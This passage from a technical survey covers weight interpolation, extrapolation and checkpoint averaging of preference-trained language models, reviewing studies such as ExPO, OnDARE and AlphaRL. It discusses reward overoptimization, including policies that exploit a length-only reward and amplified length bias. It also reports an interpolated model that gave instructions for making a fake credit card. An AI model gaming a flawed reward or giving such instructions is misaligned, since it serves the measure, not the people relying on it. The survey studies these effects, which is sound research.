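where $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $z$ are the logits of the reference model and the policy. Mixing of this kind reproduces the optimum for $\beta/\eta$ exactly over whole responses but only approximately token by token.

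Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, though it allows a different $\eta$ for each user or prompt. Mixing the weights produces a single model that needs only the usual time and memory. But when Liu and colleagues tried both methods with Zephyr-7B on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10, the single model's answers scored lower.

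They also used the mixture to choose a new $\beta$ for retraining. MT-Bench scores stayed near their peak at $\eta=0.5$, so they retrained Zephyr-7B with twice the original $\beta$. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, but it kept more of its mathematical ability and scored higher overall on a separate set of six benchmarks.

Their summary-length task shows relocation with a reward that is wrong by design. It rewarded only length, so a policy could earn the reward by copying the start of an article and stopping at the right length. As $\eta$ rose, the policy earned more of this reward, but PaLM 2 judged its summaries to be worse. The same happened with policies retrained at the matching values of $\beta$. A smaller $\eta$ preserved summary quality only because it made the policy optimize less for length.

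### Merging at every training step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, argue that a single merge after training can only trade one model's strengths for the other's. They merge at every step of training instead. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the weights after pre-training, so that $\tau=\theta_0-\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the change made by supervised fine-tuning. An ordinary training step adds an update $\Delta_t$ to the current weights. Their main method, OnDARE, uses

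$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+(1-w)\,F(\Delta_t)+w\,F(\tau),$$

where $w$ is a small merging weight and $F$ keeps a random subset of the entries and sets the rest to zero. A variant called OnTIES keeps the largest entries and, where the two changes have opposite signs, uses only the larger one.

Despite its name, this rule does not interpolate towards the reference model. Lu and colleagues first tried merging the policy's entire accumulated change at each step, but training was unstable. The final rule merges only the latest update, and its term $wF(\tau)$ always points in the direction from the pre-trained model to the reference model. Since the policy starts at the reference model, this term pushes it further in that direction. The push is very small. At $w=5\times10^{-7}$, which gave the highest average benchmark score, a thousand steps add at most 0.05% of $\tau$.

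The researchers trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. They measured abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading on 12 benchmarks, and used GPT-4-based judges on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 to estimate how much people would like the answers. The table gives changes relative to ordinary DPO training. The single merge is a linear combination of the policy and the reference model.

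| Model | Method | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Single merge | +0.2 | −0.03 | −0.96 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | OnDARE | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Single merge | −0.2 | −0.28 | −1.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | OnDARE | +1.1 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Single merge | −1.2 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | OnDARE | +1.3 | +0.19 | +1.57 |

On AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 0.80 points and the larger one's by 0.95. The single merge lowered both scores by more than that, so the merged models scored below the reference models as well as the trained ones. If scores rose to one peak and then fell between the reference model and the trained one, no merged model could score below both. Either the merged models do not lie on such a curve, or differences of this size are noise.

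OnDARE avoided this loss in preference scores, but merging may not account for all of its gains. With $w=0$, the rule only drops random parts of each update, much like the older ChildTuning method. On LLaMA-3-8B, ChildTuning raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.04 points, about two thirds of OnDARE's gain, though it hardly changed either preference score on the smallest model. OnDARE's MT-Bench score fell towards that of ordinary training as the interval between merges increased from 5 steps to 200. OnDARE also needs extra memory to store $\tau$.

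The experiment closest to overoptimization used an extremely weak KL penalty, $\beta=0.001$, on Qwen1.5-7B. Ordinary DPO fell to 6.25 on MT-Bench, below the reference model's score of about 6.9, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. So merging during training can prevent a decline under a weak penalty. But without each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, we can't tell whether merging did more than keep the policy closer to that model.

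### Comparison with earlier checkpoints

If interpolation only moves a policy, an interpolated model should resemble a checkpoint from earlier in training. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose this in *The Thinking Spectrum*, after merging the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 at each of two sizes, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The Instruct models tend to answer directly, while the Thinking models write out long reasoning first.

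The weights of the models in these pairs are unusually far apart. The distance is 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector for the smaller pair and 3.8% for the larger, compared with about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges. Linear interpolation still produced working models, but randomly removing half of the weight differences and rescaling the rest almost destroyed the models' ability to use language.

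As the weight on the Thinking model increased, accuracy and response length changed slowly up to a weight of about 0.6, then rose quickly between 0.6 and 0.7. This interval was tested in steps of 0.01, with each experiment repeated 20 times. For the larger pair, most of the gain on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder 2025 AIME, it came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT, the most difficult of the three, improvement only began at around 0.69.

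Lan and colleagues compare this to abilities that emerge suddenly during training. However, behaviour can change suddenly even when the network changes gradually inside. Suppose that a response contains reasoning only if it begins with a particular token, and that as the interpolation weight goes from 0 to 1, that token's logit rises linearly from 25 below that of the only competing token to 15 above it. The token's probability is then 5% at an interpolation weight of 0.55, 27% at 0.6, 73% at 0.65 and 95% at 0.7.

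Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, describe a smooth accuracy curve for the same 4-billion-parameter pair. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 78.4% for the Instruct model, then 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 88.2% for the Thinking model. The two accounts can be reconciled, because widely spaced weights can miss a narrow jump, and averaging over benchmarks smooths out jumps that occur at different weights. The share of responses in thinking mode rose from zero at 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.5, the share was 83% on school mathematics but only about half on AIME, which fits the finding that harder problems need a higher weight.

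In both studies, some merged models beat the Thinking model while writing shorter responses. Lan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy levelled off partway through training while responses kept getting longer, and merging returns the model to roughly where accuracy levelled off. They acknowledge that Qwen's developers did not train the Thinking model this way, so the supposed path has no real checkpoints to compare with the merged models. Merging does not always improve on the reasoning model's accuracy. When Yang and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a weight of 0.7, accuracy was 66.2%, slightly below the reasoning model's 67.3%.

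Evidence from real checkpoints counts against a close match between interpolation and early stopping. Lin and colleagues' comparison included early stopping, which selects a checkpoint from the training run, and interpolation performed better overall. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that early checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning produced more varied solutions to mathematics problems, while late ones were more often right on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning reached higher first-attempt accuracy, with less data, when it started from an average of an early and a late checkpoint than when it started from either one. This is weaker evidence, because a merge can outperform the two checkpoints it averages without outperforming every checkpoint between them.

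Noise may explain the difference. Suppose the useful change grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while noise accumulates like a random walk, growing with the square root of that number. A checkpoint halfway through training then has half the useful change but 71% of the final noise. Interpolating the final policy at $\eta=0.5$ leaves half of each. The interpolated policy therefore has less noise for the same useful change, even though it comes from a single run.

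### A merge that restored neither ability

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where interpolation failed to recover abilities lost in training. The paper studies reward models that score how well a generated image fits its prompt and how good it looks. Developers often build these by training a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on human preferences. HPSv3, an existing reward model, predicted preferences correctly 66.8% of the time, up from 56.6% for its starting model. But its accuracy on tests of visual understanding fell from 89.4% to 76.5%. These tests show an image with one correct and one incorrect description, which may differ in the objects' attributes, positions or number.

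Su and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen3-2B, a vision-language model, and interpolated between the weights of the two models. Preference accuracy was higher than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, but the unmerged reward model still scored highest. Visual understanding was worse than the straight-line prediction, especially at small $\eta$, where the merged model was closest to Qwen3-2B and should have kept most of its original ability.

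Linear mode connectivity doesn't rule this out, because it concerns performance on the fine-tuning task and the visual tests measured a different one. The part of the network that converts internal features into a reward may also have contributed, because it was trained on the fine-tuned model's features and at small $\eta$ it receives features closer to the original model's. In the same study's experiments with more conservative fine-tuning, earlier checkpoints also had worse visual understanding than later ones, so the interpolated models resemble training checkpoints in this respect.

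Changing the training data worked better. The researchers added pairs of correct and incorrect descriptions of the same image, which made up about 24% of the final training mixture. The new reward model predicted preferences with 66.3% accuracy and had much stronger visual understanding than existing reward models trained on preferences. The added pairs contained information about which descriptions were correct, which no interpolation between the old weights could have supplied.

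### The effect on reward errors

Interpolation weakens everything a policy learned, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Zephyr-7B and a request for help making a fake credit card. The trained policy strongly advised against it. When they mixed in the reference model's outputs so that $\eta$ was 1/6, the model said it did not condone crime but then gave a general overview of how to do it. At $\eta=0$ it gave instructions.

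How much interpolation reduces overoptimization depends on how far training has gone. Suppose a policy has reached $k$ times the distance at which gold reward peaks, and setting $\eta=0.5$ halves the policy's distance along the same curve. The formula of Gao and colleagues then gives the following shares of the peak gold reward.

| Distance reached | Trained policy | After halving the distance |
|---|---|---|
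| At the peak | 100% | 85% |
| 1.36 times the peak distance | 94% | 94% |
| 2 times | 61% | 100% |
| 2.72 times | 0% | 94% |

Halving the policy's distance from the reference model helps if that distance is more than $e/2\approx1.36$ times the peak distance, and hurts if it is less. The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so some interpolation could be a sensible precaution for a developer who suspects overoptimization but has no gold reward. A stronger KL penalty would give the same kind of protection, but would require another training run.

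Choosing the best $\eta$ still requires a score from outside training. In Liu and colleagues' summarization experiments, a reinforcement-learning policy did better with $\eta$ above 1, meaning it had stopped short of the peak, while a DPO policy on the same task did better with $\eta$ below 1. Ramé and colleagues' WARP also moves back towards the starting model, but after merging several policies.

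Early stopping could protect against the reward's errors better than interpolation if a policy learns them late. Suppose a run learns all of its useful change $u$ in the first half of training and all of its error $v$ in the second. The halfway checkpoint has the task vector $u$, whereas interpolating the final policy at $\eta=0.5$ gives $\frac12u+\frac12v$. The DPO runs of Rafailov and colleagues that peaked a quarter of the way through training are consistent with late errors, but a policy that kept moving in one direction could also peak early. Lin and colleagues' result favouring interpolation concerns lost abilities and the learned reward, so it doesn't show which method would give a higher gold reward.

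## Extrapolating beyond the trained policy

Interpolation suits a policy that has moved too far from its reference model. Extrapolation suits a policy that stopped too soon. Zheng and colleagues call their version ExPO. It needs only the weights of the reference model, $\theta_0$, and of the trained policy, $\theta_1$, and it computes

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, the task vector becomes 1.5 times as long, which has roughly the same effect as retraining with the KL penalty reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/1.5$. A developer can try several values of $\alpha$ for a 7-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB graphics card, which has far too little memory to train such a model.

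### The first-order argument

Zheng and colleagues interpolated between SFT models and preference-trained ones, and found that the rewards of the interpolated models usually fell between those of the two original models. They then assumed that the trained policy $\theta_1$ is itself an interpolation between the reference model $\theta_0$ and a better model $\theta_2$ that nobody has trained. If $\theta_1=(1-\gamma)\theta_0+\gamma\theta_2$, solving for $\theta_2$ gives the ExPO formula with $\alpha=1/\gamma-1$. For example, a policy three quarters of the way from the reference model to the better one needs $\alpha=1/3$.

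Whether a better model lies further along the line depends on the slope at $\theta_1$. Let $\Omega(\theta)$ measure how well a model's answers match human preferences. For a small step,

$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\delta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\delta,$$

so a little extrapolation helps if the last term is positive. Zheng and colleagues consider this likely because training has raised $\Omega$ between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. But a higher score at $\theta_1$ only shows that the average slope along the line is positive. A policy that has passed its peak and is still better than the reference model also has a higher score, and extrapolating it makes it worse.

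The argument therefore also assumes that training stopped before the best point on the line. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model, and the policy learns about the reward only from labels or scores on whole texts, which are a sparse and noisy signal. These reasons don't guarantee it, since some of the DPO runs in Rafailov and colleagues' study peaked early in training.

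### Twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve published models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, trained with DPO, repeated rounds of DPO, or reinforcement learning. For each model, they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and kept the value whose answers scored highest on average under an open reward model. None of the twelve models had been trained with that reward model.

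All twelve models then scored higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline. It gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The length-controlled gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points and averaged 2.1, compared with 4.4 for the raw win rate, so correcting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 had the largest raw gain, 10.1 points, but its length-controlled gain was 2.4.

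The table shows five of the models, with their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Chosen $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 0.5 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 62.6% → 59.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.5 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 27.1% → 30.5% |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.3 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 14.0% → 28.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-iter | 0.3 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 67.3% → 59.6% |
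| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 30.4% → 31.2% |

Mathematics improved in six of the twelve models and got worse in the other six. LLaMA-3-8B-iter lost 7.7 points on GSM8K while gaining on both chat benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues argue that ExPO generally leaves abilities intact, but they base this on an average over six ability tests, which hides this loss.

### Training on less data and extrapolating further

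In a second set of experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback's 61,000 comparisons, then extrapolated each resulting policy. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7%. The last column is the fraction of data multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

| Data used | Best $\alpha$ | Win rate before | Win rate after | Data × $(1+\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
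| 5% | 25 | 9.1% | 14.7% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 8 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 1.3 |

After extrapolation, the policy trained on 20% of the data beat the one trained on all of it by 4 points. The comparison is not quite even, because only the extrapolated policy had a setting tuned on extra prompts. When ExPO is also applied to the fully trained policy, the lead falls to 1.1 points. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether training on the extra prompts would have helped more than using them to tune ExPO. Training on the 1,000 comparisons in the development set raised the 20% policy's reward model score from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08.

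Much of this pattern seems to arise because a policy that stopped training earlier needs a larger $\alpha$ to reach about the same place. If the task vector grows in proportion to the amount of data, the last column gives the distance of each best point in units of the full run's task vector. These distances lie between 0.6 and 1.3, although the values of $\alpha$ differ by a factor of more than 80.

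The peaks also range from 14.7% to 21.3%, whereas they would all be the same if the runs differed only in their position along one common curve. Noise could explain why the shortest runs do badly. If noise grows only with the square root of training time, as in the earlier comparison with checkpoints, scaling the 5% run up to the full run's useful change leaves it with about 4.5 times the full run's noise. Longer runs have less noise after this scaling but more time to learn the reward's errors, so an intermediate amount of data could be best, as it was here. This doesn't explain why the full run's peak is well above the 40% run's, so differences between individual runs probably matter too.

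Zheng and colleagues then kept the data at 20% and raised the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. Before extrapolation, the resulting policies scored somewhat higher than the original one, but still below the best score that ExPO had reached from the original run. Extrapolating them gave lower peak scores than extrapolating the original policy. If the extra training had only moved the policy further along the same line, a smaller $\alpha$ would have brought it to the same peak. The training path must have bent away from that line, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy overfitted and learned spurious features such as length. Part of ExPO's success may therefore come from stopping training before the policy learns those features, since extrapolation only enlarges what the policy has already learned.

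### Amplification of length bias

The preferred responses in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a policy can match many of the preferences by writing longer responses. For the policy trained on 40% of the data, even a very small $\alpha$ made responses much longer without a lasting rise in reward. Rewards were generally highest with responses of 500 to 600 tokens. The policies trained with a higher learning rate or for more passes were equally sensitive to $\alpha$.

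A small change in weights can have a large effect on length because it changes the probability of stopping after every sentence. Suppose the reference model stops after any given sentence with probability 10%, and the trained policy with probability 5%. Their answers average 10 and 20 sentences. If extrapolation continues the change in the log-odds of stopping, the average becomes 29 sentences at $\alpha=0.5$ and 41 at $\alpha=1$. Extrapolation can thus turn a mild preference for longer answers into rambling just by amplifying a change that training already made.

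Length-controlled win rates partly correct for a judge's bias toward long answers, but not for other biases that the training data also reflects. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval, so amplifying a quirk in GPT-4's preferences could raise the measured win rate even if people didn't like the result.

### Movement along the overoptimization curve

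The formula of Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of when extrapolation pays. Suppose that a policy has gone $k$ times the distance at which gold reward peaks, and that extrapolation multiplies this distance by $1+\alpha$. Setting the gold rewards before and after equal to each other shows that extrapolation helps only if

$$k<e\,(1+\alpha)^{-(1+\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Helps if the policy stopped before | Share of the peak gain kept if the policy was already at the peak |
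|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% of the peak distance | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 89% |
| 1 | 68% | 61% |
| 2.5 | 47% | below the reference model |

A poor choice of $\alpha$ within ExPO's usual range does fairly little harm. But the large values that worked after training on 5% or 20% of the data would severely degrade a policy that had already reached its peak performance.

Choosing $\alpha$ with an outside reward model keeps ExPO near the peak of that model's scores, which may not be the peak of true quality. If the reward model also overrates long answers, its scores will keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, and the chosen $\alpha$ will be too large. An ensemble can't detect this kind of shared error either. The reward model also scored only answers to UltraFeedback prompts, so its average could easily miss a loss in mathematics like that of LLaMA-3-8B-iter. For seven of the twelve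 published models, the best $\alpha$ was 0.5, the largest that Zheng and colleagues tried, so the experiments don't locate the peak for those models.

### Pairs that do not extrapolate

Whether ExPO works depends on how the two models are related. Zheng and colleagues tested other kinds of pair, again with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models that came from different base models quickly caused the model to collapse, which is unsurprising because such models need not be linearly mode connected. Extrapolating between two separately tuned versions of OpenChat with the same base model gave no benefit, and neither did extrapolating between two preference-trained versions of Gemma.

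In the OpenChat pair, neither model was the starting point for the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality may peak somewhere between such models. The second model can then be better than the first and still lie on a downward slope. The first-order argument does not cover this case, and that gap seems to have had a practical effect here.

Extrapolation can also fail when one model was trained from the other. Extrapolating from a base Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the aim of supervised fine-tuning, which is to imitate demonstrations rather than directly optimize for preferences. The size of the weight change may also matter. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning changed weights by one to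 two orders of magnitude more than reinforcement learning did. After supervised fine-tuning, the same $\alpha$ therefore moves the weights much further, which makes the linear approximation more likely to fail.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Most recent work on extrapolation concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for example by testing whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. The usual aim is to save computation by using early checkpoints to predict the result of a training run.

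Cai and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size, to the change that training made to each weight matrix. Keeping only the largest component, rescaled to the length of the whole change, recovered 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. This component also changed almost linearly during training. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation showed neither property.

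Their method, AlphaRL, fits a linear relation between this component and accuracy at the early checkpoints, then solves for the component that would match the fully trained model's accuracy. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base under three reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | 40% of training | 40% plus AlphaRL | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
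| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

AlphaRL recovered nearly all of the missing improvement under DAPO, two thirds of it under GRPO and about half under RLOO. It never beat full training on average. One of the six benchmarks was also the source of the accuracies used for the fit. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength of the rescaled component in a separate test, performance peaked at about 0.7 of full strength, so a larger change in the dominant direction brought no further gain.

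Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, collect the changes to each weight matrix from every early training step and find the main direction those changes share. Their method, RELEX, then fits a straight line to the movement along that direction and extends it to a later step. They compared RELEX with other methods after 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

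| Model | Full training | ExPO | AlphaRL | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.4 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.3 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 46.2 |

Wei and colleagues attribute RELEX's advantage to noise removal, which is plausible because a direction estimated from many checkpoints contains less noise than the change at a single checkpoint. But the effect was modest in their direct test on the MATH benchmark. Extrapolating from the first 75 steps to step 500 gave 71.6% with the extracted direction and 70.7% with the raw weights. Extrapolating in a straight line mattered much more. A polynomial fitted to the same movement gave 17.8% by step 200 and 0.2% by step 300.

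Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most individual weights followed a line closely in 13 training set-ups, with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The pattern persisted with a learning rate ten times higher, with a simpler optimizer, and when training began from a base model. To explain these straight paths, they argue that a reward for the final answer gives a very noisy signal about individual tokens, so most of the updates cancel over time and leave a steady drift along the patterns that successful responses most often share. Assuming the policy stays close to its starting point, they prove that the gradient remains near a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start.

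The same cancellation would not remove a consistent error. If a learned reward always scores long answers slightly too high, its high-scoring responses will tend to be long, and length will become part of the steady drift. Training along a straight path can therefore be predictable even when the reward is wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues matched standard training 6.1 times faster by alternating weight extrapolation with periods of real training. They also extrapolated the models' outputs, which improved performance by 4.2% on average and avoided a collapse that occurred late in real training. Like the ExPO runs with little data, this suggests that extrapolating from a part of training where the model is still improving can avoid problems that continued training would cause. Output extrapolation is not reliably better, though, since it was the weakest method for two of the three models in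 Wei and colleagues' comparison.

### Where extrapolation stops helping

All of these gains start from checkpoints taken while training was still improving the model. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation near the end of a long run. They took the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at steps 2,600 and 3,600 and extrapolated past the later checkpoint by half the distance between them. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 49.2%, compared with 50.8% at step 3,600, and the responses were 13% longer. Extrapolating by a quarter of the distance gave 47.5%. These losses are within the noise, since the later checkpoint's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across four rounds of evaluation, but there is no sign of a gain, as one would expect once performance has levelled off along the line.

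SURGE, the method that Yang, Fan and colleagues propose, keeps the main components of the later checkpoint's change from the start of training and takes the rest from the earlier checkpoint, so the resulting weights are off the line that simple extrapolation follows. It reached 54.2% on AIME. That difference is also smaller than the noise, but accuracy rose on all nine mathematics benchmarks for this model, by 2.1 points on average. Changing the weights after training may therefore still improve a model somewhat, even where a longer step in the same direction doesn't.

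### Extrapolating away from a known flaw

Checkable rewards can be wrong too. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied programming problems in which a slow program can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones. From the same SFT model, they trained one policy with a loose reward that used only the small tests and another with a strict reward that used more or all of them. They then extrapolated from the loose policy through the strict one:

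$$\theta_{\text{strict}}+\alpha(\theta_{\text{strict}}-\theta_{\text{loose}}).$$

Subtracting the loose policy from the strict one gives a direction that points away from the flaw. Suppose the loose run has learned the useful change $u$ and the whole error $v$, while the strict run has learned $u+0.3v$. The difference is $-0.7v$, and adding it to the strict policy at $\alpha=0.43$ cancels the remaining error. ExPO can't do this because its direction contains $u$ and $v$ with the same sign.

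In the 32-billion-parameter model, extrapolating past the strict policy reduced failures from exceeding time or memory limits below the level reached by training. At $\alpha=1$, correct programs also ran 1.14 times as fast on the 141 problems that both the strict and the extrapolated policy solved. But wrong answers and crashes increased as these failures fell, and the share of hard problems solved stayed almost flat up to $\alpha=0.5$. That share dropped at extreme values of $\alpha$, mostly because responses ran out of tokens before producing a usable program. The stable range was narrower in a 7-billion-parameter model.

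Extrapolation can therefore counteract a reward error when a second reward identifies the direction of that error. The developer must already know about the flaw and be able to train two policies that differ mainly in how much they exploit it. The experiments cover only competitive programming, where the size of a test input provides a convenient scale. Ordinary preference data has no comparable scale for separating length from quality.

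### Extrapolation and conservatism

ExPO does the opposite of a stronger KL penalty, but it is not exactly the opposite of conservatism, because it uses only one trained policy and so has no disagreement to penalize or reward. It makes the policy more confident in everything it learned in training, so the result depends on what the policy learned.

The earlier example with three responses shows how much extrapolation can help or harm. In the sound runs, with implicit rewards of (1, 0, 0), extrapolating at $\alpha=1$ raises the probability of the good response A from 58% to 79%. In the faulty run, with rewards of (1, 3, 0), it lowers the probability of A from 11% to 2% and raises that of the bad response B to 98%. Spherical merging, which combines runs while preserving the length of their task vectors, implicitly extrapolates, so it can also strengthen an error that the runs share.

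When the reward checks what the developer wants, extrapolating an unfinished run is mostly harmless. The direction contains little consistent error, and the main risks are noise, curvature and overshooting the plateau, all of which show up as lower accuracy on held-out problems. With a learned preference reward, extrapolation is harmless only while the policy is short of its gold-reward peak, and the developer can't locate that peak from the training reward. This requires an outside score that doesn't share the reward's biases, along with tests of any abilities that score might miss. Without them, extrapolating is riskier than moving the policy back, because overshooting the peak does more harm than falling short of it by the same factor.

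## Averaging checkpoints from one training run

Interpolation and extrapolation both use a single trained policy. A training run also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different steps, and averaging them takes almost no compute. A developer can deploy the average or use it as the reference for further training. A deployed average usually lies closer to the SFT model than the last checkpoint does, but a reference that follows the policy loosens the KL constraint and can let the policy drift further from the SFT model.

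### Uniform and exponential averages

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after training step $t$. The uniform average of the last $k$ checkpoints, saved every $s$ steps up to step $T$, is

$$\bar\theta=\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\theta_{T-js}.$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) instead adds a little of the current weights at every step:

$$m_t=(1-\mu)\,m_{t-1}+\mu\,\theta_t,$$

with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The weights from $j$ steps ago count for $\mu(1-\mu)^j$ of the average, so old ones fade gradually, and the developer only has to store one extra copy of the model.

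If training moves the weights along a straight line at constant speed, either average equals the weights from an earlier step. The uniform average lies $(k-1)s/2$ steps before the last checkpoint, and the EMA lies about $(1-\mu)/\mu$ steps back. Averaging five checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart gives the weights from 2,000 steps before the last one, and an EMA with $\mu=0.01$ gives the weights from about 99 steps back. If the path bends, the average lies off it and may be better or worse than any checkpoint on it.

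### Why checkpoints are weak ensemble members

Averaging keeps errors that the checkpoints share, and checkpoints from one run share a reward model or preference data and most of their training path. Even an error specific to that run stays in the average if the policy learned it early, because every later checkpoint contains it. Averaging weakens an error learned late, because the earlier checkpoints lack it, but stopping training earlier would do the same.

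Averaging checkpoints from one run cancels even noise poorly. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of interpolation with early stopping, that useful change grows in proportion to the number of steps and that noise accumulates like a random walk. The table gives each as a share of its size in the final policy.

| Policy | Useful change | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy | 100% | 100% |
| Checkpoint three quarters of the way through | 75% | 87% |
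| Average of all checkpoints from the second half | 75% | 82% |
| Final policy interpolated at $\eta=0.75$ | 75% | 75% |
| Average of four separate runs | 100% | 50% |

Every checkpoint in the second half contains all the noise from the first half, so averaging them can reduce only the noise that came later. The average is slightly better than a single checkpoint at the same point on the path but worse than interpolating the final policy.

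Averaging works better if training has levelled off and the weights are fluctuating around a fixed point. Checkpoints that are far enough apart then have nearly independent noise, and averaging $k$ of them divides that noise by about $\sqrt k$, as averaging separate runs does. But averaging does not remove errors that come from the reward. If the errors of five checkpoints have an average correlation of 0.9, their mean has 92% of the error variance of a single checkpoint, according to Afrin and Shihab's formula.

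### Deploying the averaged model

Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, tested averaging checkpoints from preference training to produce the final model. They trained Gemma-2B-it on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They updated only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. They scored the models on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hate speech, and TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, and counted the two scores equally.

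Training raised the combined score from 0.4435 to 0.4863. A uniform average of five late checkpoints, spaced 3,000 steps apart, scored 0.4891. This extra gain is about a fifteenth of the gain from training, and all of it came from TruthfulQA. On that benchmark's single-answer version, the gain is about nine of the 817 questions. Yu and Choi also chose this average by comparing many combinations on the same benchmarks, which favours lucky results.

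Giving more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss raised the score to 0.4920. But training loss measures how well a model fits the preference data, including any errors in it, so a low loss can reflect learned flaws as well as useful changes. Three merging methods that are more elaborate all scored slightly below the final checkpoint in a separate set of evaluations. The five averaged checkpoints were centred about three quarters of the way through the run, but the published comparison is with the last checkpoints, not with one from that point. Neither benchmark measures the quality of written answers, so these results are weak evidence about overoptimization.

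### How a moving reference loosens the constraint

Iterative DPO trains in several rounds and uses the policy from each round as the reference for the next, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move within a round but not its total drift from the SFT model.

Suppose that the reward $r$ stays the same and each round reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalization. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $n$ rounds, the policy is

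$$\pi_n\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{nr/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty strength $\beta/n$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ thus allow as much drift as one round at $\beta\approx0.033$.

The policy moves more slowly if the reference is an average. When logits are linear in the weights, averaging the policies' weights also averages the multiples of $r/\beta$ they have accumulated. Each new round produces a policy whose multiple is 1 more than the reference's. The table shows the result for four kinds of reference.

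| Reference for the next round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 100 |
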